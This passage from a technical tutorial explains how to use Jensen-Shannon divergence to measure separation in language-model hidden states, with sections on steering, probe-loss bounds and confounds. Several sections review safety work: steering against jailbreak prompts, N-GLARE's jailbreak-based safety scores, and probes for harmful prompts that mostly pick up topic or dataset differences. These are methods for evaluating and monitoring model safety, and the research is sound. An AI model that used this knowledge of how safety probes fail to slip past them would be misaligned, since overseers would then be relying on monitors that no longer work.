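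The sum can also understate how well the features together separate two datasets. Suppose two features each fire half the time in both datasets, but always together in one and never together in the other. Each has a JSD of 0, yet the pair identifies the dataset with certainty. The sum is useful for measuring how far a set of firing rates is from a target, since it is zero only if every rate matches, but it doesn't measure joint separation.

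### Steering with firing rates

Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its hidden states while it runs. Morise's framework, DESSIRT (Divergence from Empirical SAE Statistics via Information Theory), searches for a vector that brings the firing rates on an anchor dataset, which represents the model before steering, closer to those on a target dataset.

Adding $\alpha v$ to the hidden state changes the encoder's input to feature $i$ by $\alpha(W_{\text{enc}}v)_i$. Morise treats the firing rate as an S-shaped function of this input, so for small changes

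$$\Delta p_i \approx \alpha\beta\,p_i(1-p_i)\,(W_{\text{enc}}v)_i$$

where $\beta$ sets how steep the S-shape is. With this approximation and its second-order term, the summed JSD becomes a quadratic function of the vector, which is easy to minimise. The algorithm builds the vector from a small number of decoder directions. It adds one feature at a time, choosing the one that lowers the sum most, and skips features that would move the model too far from the firing rates of ordinary text.

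Because of the factor $p_i(1-p_i)$, features with firing rates near 50% are the easiest to shift. If a feature never fires in the anchor dataset, the approximation keeps its rate at zero for any vector, even though a strong enough vector could activate it in the real model. DESSIRT therefore can't account for a vector switching on a rare feature that fires only in the target dataset. The approximation also treats each feature separately, but the main SAE in the study keeps only the 256 largest of 65,536 activations, so a feature can stop firing because other activations have grown.

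Morise tested the method by having Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write questions about debate topics. The steering vector was meant to push the model towards one of seven kinds of question, such as questions about causes, evidence or alternatives, and the prompt didn't specify which. Another language model judged 200 outputs for each setting. At the best steering strength, over 90% of outputs were of the intended kind for four of the kinds, and about 60% to 70% were for the other three. DESSIRT did better than SDCV on every kind except questions about scope. SDCV is an existing method that selects features by the difference in their mean activation relative to its variability.

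The results on Gemma-2-9B were more mixed. For questions about scope, DESSIRT reached 92.5% when steering at layer 31, compared with 59.5% for SDCV and 25.5% for asking in the prompt. At layer 20, SDCV scored higher than DESSIRT on the same questions, 75.5% to 64%. Asking in the prompt did better than DESSIRT on questions about criteria, 97.5% to 80%. Many of the other differences were only a few percentage points, a small gap for a sample of 200 outputs. Each figure is the best over several settings, and DESSIRT had an extra setting to vary.

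These comparisons don't show that the JSD causes the gains, because DESSIRT and SDCV differ in both how they select features and how they combine them. Testing this would require replacing only the JSD with another measure, such as the squared difference in firing rates.

The framework can also track an intervention's effect through later layers. Morise fed prepared text to the Llama model, added the steering vector at layer 16 for a single token, and recorded which features fired at layers 16, 20, 24, 28 and 31. At each layer, the summed JSD from the target firing rates varied with the vector's strength in a roughly parabolic curve, and the minimum fell at a similar strength across layers. This suggests that the shift towards the target persisted through the later layers. The JSD values themselves can't be compared across layers because each layer has its own SAE.

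At the next token, the curve at layer 16 looked almost the same, mostly because the hidden states were averaged over four tokens, which still included the altered one. Feeding in the token the steered model chose, instead of the prepared token, also made little difference. Morise concludes that steering has to be repeated at every token to have a lasting effect.

A final experiment steered the model towards harmless answers on 100 jailbreak prompts, which are designed to get around its safety training. A simpler version of DESSIRT, which uses only the first-order effect on the JSD, gave the highest overall safety scores among the steering methods. The features it selected first were not mainly those whose firing rates differed most between harmful and harmless answers. Of the top ten, four responded to dangerous content or to phrases of refusal or compliance, and the other six to phrases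 such as "It's important" and "Thank you for sharing". The features ranked highest by JSD may therefore not be the best ones for steering.

### Choosing a score

The highest-ranking features depend on whether the score uses firing rates, activation levels or both. The table compares three ways of scoring a feature under two conditions. The middle column uses only active values and includes the rule for features that are active under only one condition. The last column gives exact zeros their own bin, as recommended earlier for single neurons.

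| Feature | JSD of firing rates (bits) | Separability score $D$ | JSD with zeros in their own bin (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fires on 30% and 10% of inputs, equally strongly | 0.047 | 0 | 0.047 |
| Fires on 2% and 0% of inputs | 0.010 | 1 | 0.010 |
| Always fires, with means four standard deviations apart | 0 | 0.955 | 0.913 |
| Fires on 100% and 0% of inputs | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last column is generally the best measure of how well one observation identifies the condition, because it reflects both how often and how strongly a feature fires. When a feature has too few active values to estimate a distribution, the JSD of firing rates is nearly as good and needs only two counts. Levels matter most for interventions such as APP, which treat a feature's high and low values differently.

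Rare features that fire under only one condition can detect that condition with few false alarms. If a feature fires on 2% of inputs from one condition and 0% from the other, its firing identifies the condition with certainty. With rates of 30% and 10%, firing gives the first condition a probability of only 75% when the two are equally likely. The rare feature has an 87% chance of firing at least once over 100 independent inputs from the first condition. It therefore makes sense to report such features separately instead of assigning them the maximum score in an average.

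A feature that never fires on 1,000 independent inputs from the second condition could still have a true firing rate there as high as about 0.3%. At that rate, a firing would indicate the first condition with 87% probability, not certainty. If the feature fired even once in those 1,000 inputs, the rule would no longer give a score of 1, but the JSD of firing rates would fall only from 0.010 to 0.008 bits.

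All of these scores depend on the researcher's labels. A feature that responds only to dates could still score close to zero if it fires equally often and equally strongly in all 14 DBpedia categories. Filus and Pokuciński (2026) avoid labels in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* by measuring how similar the inputs that activate a feature are to one another. For each pair of these inputs, they divide the number of features active on both by the number active on at least one, then average the results over pairs. A feature that never fires scores 0.

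For SAEs trained on the image model DINOv3, this score had a correlation above 0.75 with an existing label-free measure in 16 of 18 configurations. But the score can be too low for a feature that responds to one thing in many contexts. For example, a feature for the colour red would fire on images of cars, flowers and clothes, which may have few other features in common.

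## Comparing whole hidden states

If two conditions differ only in how neurons vary together, scoring neurons one at a time misses the difference. Detecting it requires treating the whole hidden state as a single observation, which a histogram can't do. Splitting just 20 components into two bins each, with half the values in each bin, gives about a million cells. If the components are independent, two samples of 1,000 from the same distribution share about one occupied cell on average, so the estimated JSD is 0.999 bits when the true value is zero. With thousands of components, almost every observation has its own cell, and the estimate is 1 bit whatever the conditions are. A permutation test doesn't help, because every shuffle also gives 1 bit.

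### The bound from a probe's loss

A probe avoids this problem because it never estimates the two distributions. It only has to guess the condition. For a hidden state $x$, it outputs a probability $q(z\mid x)$ for each condition $z$. Its cross-entropy loss is the average of $-\log_2 q$ for the correct condition, so a probe that always answers 50:50 has a loss of 1 bit. The expected loss has two parts:

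$$L(q) = H(Z\mid X) + \mathbb{E}_X\bigl[\mathrm{KL}\bigl(P(Z\mid X)\,\|\,q(Z\mid X)\bigr)\bigr]$$

$H(Z\mid X)$ is the uncertainty about the condition that remains after seeing the hidden state, and no probe can remove it. The KL term is the penalty for stating the wrong probabilities. For two equally weighted conditions, the JSD is 1 bit minus $H(Z\mid X)$, so

$$\mathrm{JSD} = 1 - \min_q L(q) \ge 1 - L(q)$$

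If a probe has a loss of 0.35 bits on new data, the JSD is therefore at least 0.65 bits. Most machine-learning libraries give the loss in nats, and a loss of 0.35 nats is 0.505 bits, which lowers the bound to 0.495 bits. With $k$ equally weighted conditions, the bound is $\log_2 k$ minus the loss in bits.

Goodfellow and colleagues used this relation in the 2014 paper that introduced generative adversarial networks. In these systems, a generator produces artificial images and a second network, the discriminator, tries to tell them from real ones. They showed that the best possible discriminator reaches an objective of $2\,\mathrm{JSD} - \ln 4$ in nats, where the JSD is between the real and the generated images. This is the same equation, because the objective is −2 times the cross-entropy. In practice, discriminators and probes fall short of the best possible classifier, so a measured loss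 gives only a lower bound on the JSD.

In *Measuring Semantic Information Production in Generative Diffusion Models*, Handke, Koulischer and colleagues (2025) derived the same identity for models that generate images by removing noise step by step. They used it to find when an image's class becomes settled. Most of the information about the class appeared midway through the process, and it tended to appear earlier for contrasting classes such as deer and cars. They computed the remaining uncertainty from the generator's own class probabilities, without scoring these against the true class. The result is therefore an estimate, not a bound, because overconfident probabilities would understate the remaining uncertainty.

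### Held-out data, calibration and accuracy

The bound holds only for data not used to train the probe. In a model with 3,584 components per hidden state, a linear probe can almost always fit any labelling of 2,000 states perfectly, even a random one. Its training loss would then be close to zero, suggesting a JSD of 1 bit, the same failure as with the histogram. The held-out loss also has sampling error. If its standard deviation across prompts is 0.6 bits, then 400 independent test prompts give a standard error of 0.03 bits, and a measured loss of 0.35 bits supports a JSD of at least 0.60 bits with 95% confidence.

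A badly calibrated probe, whose stated probabilities don't match how often it is right, can give a low bound even when the separation is large. If a probe picks the correct condition 90% of the time and always states 90% confidence, its average loss is 0.47 bits and the bound is 0.53 bits. If it is right just as often but always states 99.99% confidence, each mistake adds over 13 bits to the total loss, the average loss rises to 1.33 bits, and the bound is negative and therefore useless. The usual remedy is to divide the probe's logits by the constant that minimizes the loss on a separate set of prompts. Even a perfectly calibrated probe can give a bound of zero, as happens when it always assigns each condition a probability of 50%.

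The conditions also need equal weight. If 90% of the prompts come from one condition, a probe that ignores the hidden state and always assigns that condition a probability of 90% has a loss of 0.47 bits. Subtracting this from 1 would give an estimated JSD of 0.53 bits, even if the true value is zero. Averaging the loss within each condition, then averaging the two results, prevents this mistake.

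Accuracy alone doesn't determine the loss, so it gives only a weaker bound. By Fano's inequality, an error rate $e$ below 50% implies a JSD of at least $1 - H_2(e)$. An error of 25% therefore guarantees only 0.19 bits. The half-decisive pair from earlier, in which half of the observations identify the condition and the other half carry no information about it, also has an error of 25%, but its JSD is 0.5 bits, and the loss of a well-calibrated probe would give a bound equal to that.

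AUROC, the AUC of the hallucination detectors described earlier, depends only on the order of the scores. A probe that gives the correct condition a probability of 50.1% every time has a perfect AUROC of 1, but its loss is 0.997 bits. An AUROC of 0.9 guarantees a total variation distance of at least 0.55, which in turn guarantees a JSD of at least about 0.23 bits, though the true JSD may be far higher. Researchers who report only accuracy or AUROC have usually computed the loss already, so they could report it without further computation.

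### Projection onto one direction

Another way to avoid working in thousands of dimensions is to reduce each hidden state to one number. The researcher picks a direction, such as the line between the two conditions' mean hidden states, and records how far each state lies along it. They then estimate the JSD between the two conditions from these numbers, as they would from a single neuron's values. By the data-processing inequality, the JSD between the projected distributions can't exceed the JSD between the full states, so apart from sampling error the estimate is also a lower bound.

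The researcher has to find the direction using different prompts from the ones they project. Suppose there are 100 prompts per condition and 1,000 independent components, none of which differs between the conditions. Chance differences across the components add up, so the two sample means are about 4.5 standard deviations apart along the line between them. Projecting the same prompts onto that line gives a JSD above 0.9 bits, while projecting new prompts gives zero.

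The line between the means often isn't the best direction for the projection. Suppose the means differ by one standard deviation in component 1 and not at all in component 2, but the two components have a correlation of 0.97 within each condition. Along the line between the means, the JSD is 0.16 bits. Subtracting most of component 2 from component 1 cancels their shared variation, so the conditions end up about four standard deviations apart and the JSD rises above 0.9 bits. A linear probe can find this direction, and its scores are a good choice for the projection. The scores don't need to be calibrated, because a histogram of held-out scores uses them only to sort observations into bins. For the overconfident probe that is right 90% of the time, the histogram gives a JSD of 0.53 bits.

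### Discretised representations

*Information Structure in Mappings* (Conklin, 2025), a doctoral thesis, keeps the histogram but applies it to one component at a time and averages the results. The thesis uses this method to study small transformers that translate sentences into formal expressions. For each label, such as a particular word, it computes the JSD between the hidden states with that label and all the others. On questions about films, the average for the middle-sized model was 0.20 for single tokens and 0.24 for pairs of adjacent tokens. Across ten training runs, runs with higher values for pairs tended to do better on new combinations of familiar words, with a correlation of 0.65. With so few runs, the true correlation could be anywhere from almost zero to 0.9.

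Averaging over components takes little compute, but Conklin acknowledges that it limits what the method can show about dependencies between them. It would miss two components that have the same sign under one condition and opposite signs under the other, just as scoring features one at a time missed the pair that fired together in only one dataset.

For language models of up to 12 billion parameters, Conklin replaced the bins with 50 random anchor points. The method rescales each hidden state to length one, compares its direction with that of every anchor, and uses a softmax to turn the comparisons into weights that sum to one. Averaging the weights under each condition gives distributions over 50 outcomes, which are easy to compare. This is equivalent to replacing each hidden state with one anchor drawn with probabilities equal to its weights, so the resulting JSD can't exceed the true one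 except through sampling noise.

The estimate can still fall far below the true divergence. Rescaling the hidden states discards any difference in their lengths. Random anchor directions in 5,120 dimensions are also nearly perpendicular to any given state, with a typical cosine of about 0.014. Even after multiplying by 100, as Conklin does, the softmax spreads a typical state over many anchors, which makes the conditions harder to distinguish. Splitting the state into smaller blocks reduces this effect but again ignores relationships between the blocks.

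The thesis introduces the JSD with two overlapping toy distributions whose divergence is 0.27 nats, or 0.39 after rescaling so that the maximum is 1. For two equally weighted distributions, the rescaling divides the JSD by 0.693, which is the same as converting it to bits. For larger sets of labels, the later chapter divides the JSD by the entropy of the labels, so its values aren't in bits.

### N-GLARE and the turning angle

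*N-GLARE* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reduces hidden states to a single angle to judge how safe a language model is without having it write any answers. It compares four types of conversation: ordinary ones, jailbreaks (attempts to get round the model's safety training), the same jailbreaks with the assistant's replies replaced by a standard refusal, and direct harmful requests.

The method records the hidden state just before each reply and averages it within the lower, middle and upper layers. Over a conversation, these states trace a path. The researchers fit a subspace to the states from ordinary conversations, and for each state $h_t$ they take the part $r_t$ that lies outside it. The turning angle compares $r_t$ with the next step of the path:

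$$\theta_t = \arccos\frac{(h_{t+1}-h_t)\cdot r_t}{\|h_{t+1}-h_t\|\,\|r_t\|}$$

An angle below 90° means that the path is moving further from ordinary behaviour. The method divides each conversation into slices by distance travelled, computes the JSD between the distributions of angles for two types of conversation in each slice, and adds up the results, so the total can exceed 1 bit.

The final safety score combines two equally weighted ratios and is not itself a JSD. The first ratio is the jailbreak–ordinary sum divided by the direct-request–ordinary sum. The second is the smallest slice value between jailbreaks and refusals divided by the largest. Both ratios discard the size of the separation. For example, a model with sums of 0.1 and 0.1 has a first ratio of 1, while a model with sums of 0.6 and 1.2 has a first ratio of 0.5, even though the second model separates both kinds of harmful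 conversation from ordinary ones much better. The comparison with refusals is also weak because the two sets of conversations contain different assistant replies, so any model whose hidden states reflect the preceding text should show some separation, even if it is unsafe.

Lin and colleagues say they evaluated over 40 models, though their results table covers 36, including Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral models. They compared the ranking with the average result of 21 red-teaming protocols, in which testers try to draw out harmful answers, with over 7,000 test cases in total. They report nearly perfect agreement within chosen subsets of models and somewhat lower but still statistically significant agreement as more models are included.

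Their table contains at least one large exception. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-2-13B-chat scored similarly on the safety tests, averaging roughly 86 and 83 out of 100, but the two ratios average 0.16 for the Llama 3 model and 1.08 for the Llama 2 model. The ranking also depends on the jailbreak dataset. Rankings from different datasets had an average Kendall correlation of 0.54, so about 23% of model pairs swapped places. That is too unstable for choosing between two similar models, although the researchers call it highly consistent.

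The method may be more useful for following one model through training. Lin and colleagues measured the separation between jailbreaks and refusals while training models to give safer answers. The separation changed before the refusal rate did in 74% of runs, by a median of 4.4 steps. It did not consistently change before the rate of unsafe answers, leading in 45% of runs and lagging in 48%. The evaluation also takes much less computation than red-teaming, though the claimed reduction of over 99% in tokens is generous because it counts reading a whole example as one token.

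### Measures based on means and covariances

Many studies of separation compare the conditions' mean hidden states, and sometimes their covariances, instead of computing a divergence between whole distributions. The covariances describe how much the components vary and how they vary together.

Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026), in *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, compared both cosine distances and covariances in GPT-OSS-20B and BERT-large, using 100 sentences per class. They averaged the final-layer hidden states over each sentence. Their cosine ratio divides the average distance between sentences from different classes by the average distance within a class, so 1 means no separation. To compare covariances, they kept the 50 directions with the most variance, measured the difference between the covariances relative to their average size, and checked its significance with a permutation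 test.

| Classes | Cosine ratio (GPT-OSS / BERT) | Covariance difference (GPT-OSS / BERT) |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science and Shakespeare | 1.41 / 1.49 | 1.24 / 1.27 |
| Information security and theory of computation | 1.36 / 1.51 | 1.27 / 1.20 |
| Hateful and other tweets | 1.01 / 1.01 | 0.42 / 0.49 |

The covariance differences for the academic topics were highly significant. For the tweets, the p-values were 0.025 and 0.130. Ponde and colleagues conclude that separation weakens as the distinction becomes less clear to humans, and that neither the location nor the shape of the distributions reliably indicates hate speech. The tweets do differ from the academic topics, but the two academic pairs don't clearly follow the same pattern, since BERT's cosine ratio is higher for the pair with more similar topics.

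The conclusion about hate speech is stronger than these measures support, because they dilute a difference that lies in a few directions. For example, suppose two classes have 1,024 independent components, the number in BERT-large, each with a standard deviation of 1. The class means are −2 and 2 in one component and zero in all the others. The cosine ratio is then about 1.008, lower than the ratio for the tweets, yet that one component separates the classes with a JSD of 0.91 bits and an error of 2.3%. Ponde and colleagues note that low separation doesn't make classification impossible. A probe tested on held-out tweets would settle whether the hidden states contain the information needed to classify them.

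Disagreement over labels also limits how much separation any measure could show for hate speech. If 20% of the labels were flipped at random, the JSD between the recorded classes would be only 0.28 bits, even if the hidden states separated the original classes perfectly.

Covariances can differ even when the means are the same, for example when one class varies more than the other. But two distributions with the same mean and covariance can still have different shapes. If a component's distribution has two narrow peaks at −1 and 1 under one condition and is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 under the other, the means and variances are the same, but the JSD is close to 1 bit.

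Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, tracks separation through the layers of 35 models for seven concepts, including negation, sentiment and credibility. At each layer, the score divides the distance between the two class means by the total spread within the classes:

$$S = \frac{\|\mu_A-\mu_B\|}{\sqrt{\tfrac12(\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_A+\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_B)}}$$

Here $\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma$ is the sum of the variances of all components. Henry warns that two layers with the same $S$ can differ in how well an ideal classifier would do, and the difference can be large. In GPT-2-XL, which has 1,600 components, credibility reached an $S$ of 1.17. If every component had the same variance, the means would be about 47 standard deviations apart and the JSD would be 1 bit. If all the variance lay along the line between the means, they would be 1.17 standard deviations apart and the JSD would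 be about 0.2 bits. $S$ can also fall from one layer to the next just because an unrelated component varies more.

### Why separation seems to grow with depth

Later layers cannot add information about a concept to the hidden states at all positions taken together, because of the data-processing inequality explained earlier. This holds even though scores for a concept often start low and rise through the layers. If no text can occur under both conditions, the text already identifies the condition, so the JSD is 1 bit from the start.

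Layers can change how easily a probe reads the difference. Take the two components that have the same sign under one condition and opposite signs under the other. No linear probe can get its loss below 1 bit on them. If the next layer multiplies them together, the product is positive under one condition and negative under the other, and a linear probe can bring its loss close to zero. The true JSD is 1 bit at both layers, so in the formula for the loss, $H(Z\mid X)$ stays the same and only the KL term shrinks. Likewise, a lower score at a late layer may mean that the information is gone or only that it is harder to read.

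At a single position, attention can still raise the true JSD. If every prompt ends with a question mark, the hidden state there has no information about the earlier words until attention brings it in. An average over positions can also gain information, because the average at one layer doesn't determine the average at the next. Henry measured separation at the final token, so those rising curves may reflect information from other positions, a change of format, or both. To tell these apart, a researcher can train a probe that reads all positions at an early layer. If the probe already detects the condition, the later rise at the final token doesn't mean the model computed it only in the later layers.

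Henry found that separation often peaks at more than one depth, with an average of 2.2 regions per concept and model. Where there were two peaks, the directions between the class means at the two depths had an average cosine similarity of only 0.12 to 0.41, depending on the concept. A probe trained at one depth may therefore fail at another even though the information is still there, so each layer needs its own probe.

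Claims about where a concept "forms" also depend on the scoring rule. The first version of Henry's paper reported that concepts peak in a similar order across models, with a median rank correlation of 0.47. The second version retracted this after a new analysis gave 0.05. Choosing the tallest peak instead of the one with the highest combined score raises the correlation to 0.43.

A probe's lower bound on JSD at one layer also applies to the full set of states at each earlier layer, although its score does not carry over. The state at one position in layer 20 depends only on the full set of states at any earlier layer. If a probe shows that the JSD at that position is at least 0.65 bits, the JSD for the full set of states at each of layers 1 to 19 must also be at least 0.65 bits, even if every probe trained on those states fails.

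## Finding out what causes a measured separation

A carefully estimated JSD well above its null value shows that the two conditions differ in the measured quantity, but not which difference between the conditions is responsible, because two sets of prompts usually differ in more ways than the researcher intended.

### The JSD within groups

A measured separation can come from a confound, which is a property that differs between the conditions and also affects the measured quantity. Topic was a confound in the earlier comparison of French and English prompts, and prompt length can be one too. Suppose a feature fires on every long prompt and no short one, and 80% of the prompts in condition A are long but only 20% of those in condition B. The feature's firing rates are then 80% and 20%, and its JSD is 0.278 bits. With 1,000 prompts per condition, that is about 200 times the value that noise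 alone would exceed 5% of the time. But within each length group the JSD is 0, because the feature fires at the same rate under both conditions.

To remove the effect of a confound, sort the prompts into groups $g$ that share a value of it, compute the JSD inside each group, and average:

$$\mathrm{JSD}_{\text{within}} = \sum_g r_g\,\mathrm{JSD}(p_g, q_g)$$

Here $p_g$ and $q_g$ are the distributions for prompts in group $g$ under the two conditions, and the shares $r_g$ sum to one. This method is called stratification, and matching gets a similar result by choosing prompts so that both conditions have the same mix of lengths. Matching is simpler but discards data. In the example, with 1,000 prompts per condition, only 200 pairs of long prompts and 200 pairs of short ones are available.

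The JSD within groups can also be higher than the overall JSD. Suppose a feature fires on 50% of long prompts under A and 10% under B, and on 90% of short prompts under A and 70% under B. If 80% of the prompts under A are long, compared with 20% under B, the overall firing rate is 58% under both conditions and the overall JSD is 0. Within the groups, the JSD averages 0.10 bits.

Stratifying makes the noise worse, because each group has fewer prompts. With 20 bins, splitting 1,000 prompts per condition into ten equal groups raises the null value from 0.007 to 0.069 bits. A permutation test for the within-group figure should therefore shuffle the condition labels only inside each group. Stratifying is also impossible when no group contains both conditions, as happens if every prompt in A is long and every prompt in B is short.

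A quick calculation can sometimes rule out a confound without any grouping. If the condition affects a feature only through length, then by the data-processing inequality the feature's JSD can't exceed the JSD between the two distributions of length. In the example, the split into long and short prompts has a JSD of 0.278 bits, so a feature with 0.5 bits must also reflect something else. (That could still be a finer difference in length, which the two categories hide.)

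### Good and bad reasoning

Some of the clearest recent examples of confounds come from studies that measured separation with AUROC or other scores instead of the JSD. The same errors apply to the JSD, because it also depends on which inputs the researcher compares.

In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) looked for features that distinguish good reasoning from bad. They took answers that a language model had produced during reinforcement learning and labelled 1,000 high-reward answers "good" and 1,000 low-reward ones "bad". They trained an SAE with 16,384 features on Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states for these answers. They measured separation with the silhouette score, which compares each answer's distance from its own class with its distance from the other class. A score of 0 means no separation, and 1 is the maximum.

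The score across all the features was 0.005. Keeping only the features that separated the classes individually, and then mapping the answers with UMAP, raised it to 0.79. Nagilla and colleagues point out that this jump comes from selecting discriminating features and then reporting how well they discriminate. Selection can raise the average JSD in the same way. If 1% of a layer's features have a JSD of 0.5 bits and the rest have 0, the average is 0.005 bits over the whole layer and 0.5 bits over the selected features. Both figures are correct, but a reader who sees only the second would overestimate the separation across the layer.

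Feature selection explained only part of the 0.79 score. With an SAE trained on ordinary text, even the 50 features that differed most between the classes gave a score of only 0.02. The score reached 0.79 only with an SAE trained on the same answers that the researchers later used to select the features and compute it. They interpreted the higher score as a fit to that sample.

Nagilla and colleagues also examined how the good and bad answers differed. A classifier given only the words of the answers reached an AUC of 0.83 in cross-validation and 0.75 on held-out answers. Three structural cues alone (length, whether the reasoning section was closed, and whether the answer was boxed) gave an AUC of 0.70. Of the good answers, 99% had a boxed answer, compared with 69% of the bad ones. This difference alone gives a JSD of 0.15 bits. They conclude that the separation is largely between complete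 and incomplete solutions.

There is strong evidence that the classes differ in visible ways, but weaker evidence that completeness is the main difference. The text classifier's AUC was still 0.83 after the words and formatting that mark an answer were removed, so it didn't depend on those cues, and the figure of 0.70 had a spread of 0.20. A more direct test would compare good and bad answers within one group, those that have a box (roughly 990 good and 690 bad). That test would be narrower, because failing to finish a solution is arguably one way of reasoning badly, and holding completeness fixed removes that part of what "good" was supposed to mean.

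### Harmful prompts and the harmless ones beside them

Studies of harmful prompts often take the harmful ones from one dataset and the harmless ones from another. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) uses 300 harmful requests from AdvBench and 300 everyday instructions from Alpaca. It warns that a probe may be detecting the source, topic or phrasing of the prompts. Stratifying by dataset can't help, since each dataset contains only harmful or only harmless prompts.

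The choice of harmless prompts can change the result completely. In *What Intermediate Layers Know*, Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026) applied the logit lens at every token of a prompt, about 69% of the way through the model, and computed the entropy of each readout. They scored each prompt by the share of token-to-token steps where the entropy moved in the direction typical of harmful prompts (down for Llama and Qwen, up for Gemma). They tested this score on three harmful datasets, first against two sets of ordinary harmless prompts and then against the harmless part of JailbreakBench, whose prompts resemble harmful ones.

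| Model | Mean AUROC, ordinary harmless prompts | Mean AUROC, similar harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.941 | 0.348 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.941 | 0.347 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.759 | 0.436 |

Nikolenko and colleagues attribute the fall to overlap between the two kinds of prompt, and describe their score as relative to the chosen harmless set. But overlap alone would lower the AUROC no further than 0.5. Values below 0.5 mean that the harmless prompts tended to score as more harmful than the harmful ones. For Llama and one of the harmful datasets, the AUROC was 0.09, so the harmless prompt scored higher in 91% of harmless–harmful pairs.

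The JSD doesn't show which distribution has the higher values. AUROCs of 0.09 and 0.91 both guarantee a JSD of at least 0.25 bits. A researcher who reported only the JSD would have found clear separation with both harmless sets and could have missed that the sign of the difference had reversed, so it is worth also reporting which condition has the higher values.

Some of the JailbreakBench labels are also debatable. One prompt in the harmless part asks for an email that gets a user to hand over login details. If some "harmless" prompts are close to harmful, even a perfect detector could score poorly on them.

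*TERM* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar dependence with the entropy of attention rows. The AUROC was close to 1 in the best layers when harmful requests were compared with school mathematics problems, but near or below 0.5 in many layers when they were compared with general harmless instructions. Mathematics problems differ from harmful requests in almost every respect, so separating the two is little evidence that the entropy tracks harm.

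### Checks, in order

Matched prompts come first because they control for many confounds at once, including some the researcher hasn't thought of. *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) used 450 pairs, each with a harmful and a harmless request on the same topic and in a similar form. Language models wrote the pairs and Schwarz reviewed them by hand. In each of five models, the probe was the direction between the mean hidden states for AdvBench and Alpaca prompts. The probes' AUROC was 0.996 to 0.999 on a broad test set, but 0.701 to 0.860 on the main set of 70 pairs. The Llama model had the largest fall, from 0.998 to 0.701. These two values imply JSDs of at least 0.80 and 0.04 bits, respectively.

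Part of this fall came from differences between topics, which raise or lower the scores of both requests in a pair. Within pairs, the harmful request had the higher score 83% to 93% of the time. The hidden states still contained information about harmfulness, since new classifiers trained on some of the pairs reached an AUROC of 0.980 to 0.995 on the others in the three models tested. The original probes had mostly learned to detect some other difference between AdvBench and Alpaca.

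The next check is a text-only baseline, a classifier that uses the words of the prompts and nothing from inside the model. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), a classifier based on counts of single words and word pairs distinguished malicious from harmless prompts with an accuracy of 0.84 to 1.00, mostly above 0.95, which was competitive with probes on the hidden states. When a baseline does this well, the probe's success is not evidence that the model represents anything beyond the wording.

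The baseline has to be simple to be useful, because the full text always has at least as high a JSD as the hidden states computed from it. The useful comparison is with what a classifier can get from word counts. (If the conditions are two states of a model given the same prompts, a text baseline has nothing to detect.)

The baseline should also cover the matched prompts. Schwarz's text classifiers fell from an AUROC of 0.976–0.987 to 0.535–0.567 when transferred to the 70 pairs, a bigger drop than the probes showed. But text classifiers trained on the pairs themselves reached about 0.95 on unseen pairs, so even carefully matched requests still differed in their wording. Adding information from the hidden states did not measurably improve this result.

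If the baseline points to particular words, inserting them into other text tests directly whether a feature responds to them. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) ran this kind of test on the 100 SAE features whose activations differed most between reasoning and other text, in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. Adding a few of each feature's most activating tokens to text that contained no reasoning activated between 45% and 90% of the features, depending on the combination.

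For the remaining features, a language model searched for counterexamples. It found non-reasoning text that activated them and paraphrases of reasoning that didn't. No feature met all of the study's criteria for representing reasoning. The insertion test is more convincing than this search, because a thorough search can probably find a counterexample for almost any feature.

The third check is a second comparison set from another source, which is needed even when a probe beats a text baseline. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), probes for unsafe prompts beat a text classifier in every test fold for all four model families, by 0.15 to 0.20 on average. On a second benchmark, whose harmless prompts are built differently, the separation was much smaller. A threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in the original benchmark caught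 only 19% to 34% in the new one.

Comparing two sets from the same condition can also help show what causes a separation. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports that a probe on an early layer separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.643, but separated two harmless collections of text with an AUROC of 0.866. The probe was largely detecting topic. The same check can be done with the JSD by computing it between two harmless sets and seeing whether the JSD between harmful and harmless prompts is any larger.

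The next step is held-out selection. After any search over features, the separation needs to be measured again on new prompts. As the SAE study shows, the search includes training the SAE and choosing a comparison set after seeing the results.

The last check is to repeat the whole procedure with another random seed or another model. This shows whether the result depends on one training run, but it can't reveal a confound in the prompts, because every model is given the same text. The entropy score of Nikolenko and colleagues looked consistent across three model families but failed in all three when the harmless prompts changed.

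A model with random weights is a useful comparison too. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends analysing the same architecture with random weights and checking whether the trained model gives a clearly stronger result. For probes, this comparison removed some false discoveries and considerably reduced the remaining effects. An untrained network still passes information about its input from layer to layer, so a probe can often read the condition from it. Any separation that also appears in the untrained network can't be something the model learned.

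### From separation to use

A separation that passes all of these checks still may not affect the model's output. Suppose one component of the hidden state is 1 for French prompts and 0 for English ones, and no later layer uses it. The JSD between its French and English distributions is 1 bit, but changing its value leaves the output unchanged. The recurrent networks with very different attention but nearly the same predictions come close to this case. A high separability score also only roughly predicted how selectively researchers could remove a concept.

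A feature whose activations have the same distribution under both conditions has a JSD of 0, but the model may still depend on it for every answer.

Testing whether a network uses a measured quantity requires an intervention, such as activation patching, and a control intervention matched to it by effect on the output. If the real intervention changes the behaviour in the way the conditions differ and the control doesn't, the output depends on that quantity, at least on those prompts and at that strength. This doesn't settle what the quantity represents. In an example from Ma and colleagues, steering with a feature that detects the word "wait" could make a model write "wait" more often and change the style of its answers, even if the feature doesn't represent reconsidering the problem. The intervention may also push the hidden state to values that never occur in normal use, and the model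 could respond to them in ways it otherwise wouldn't.

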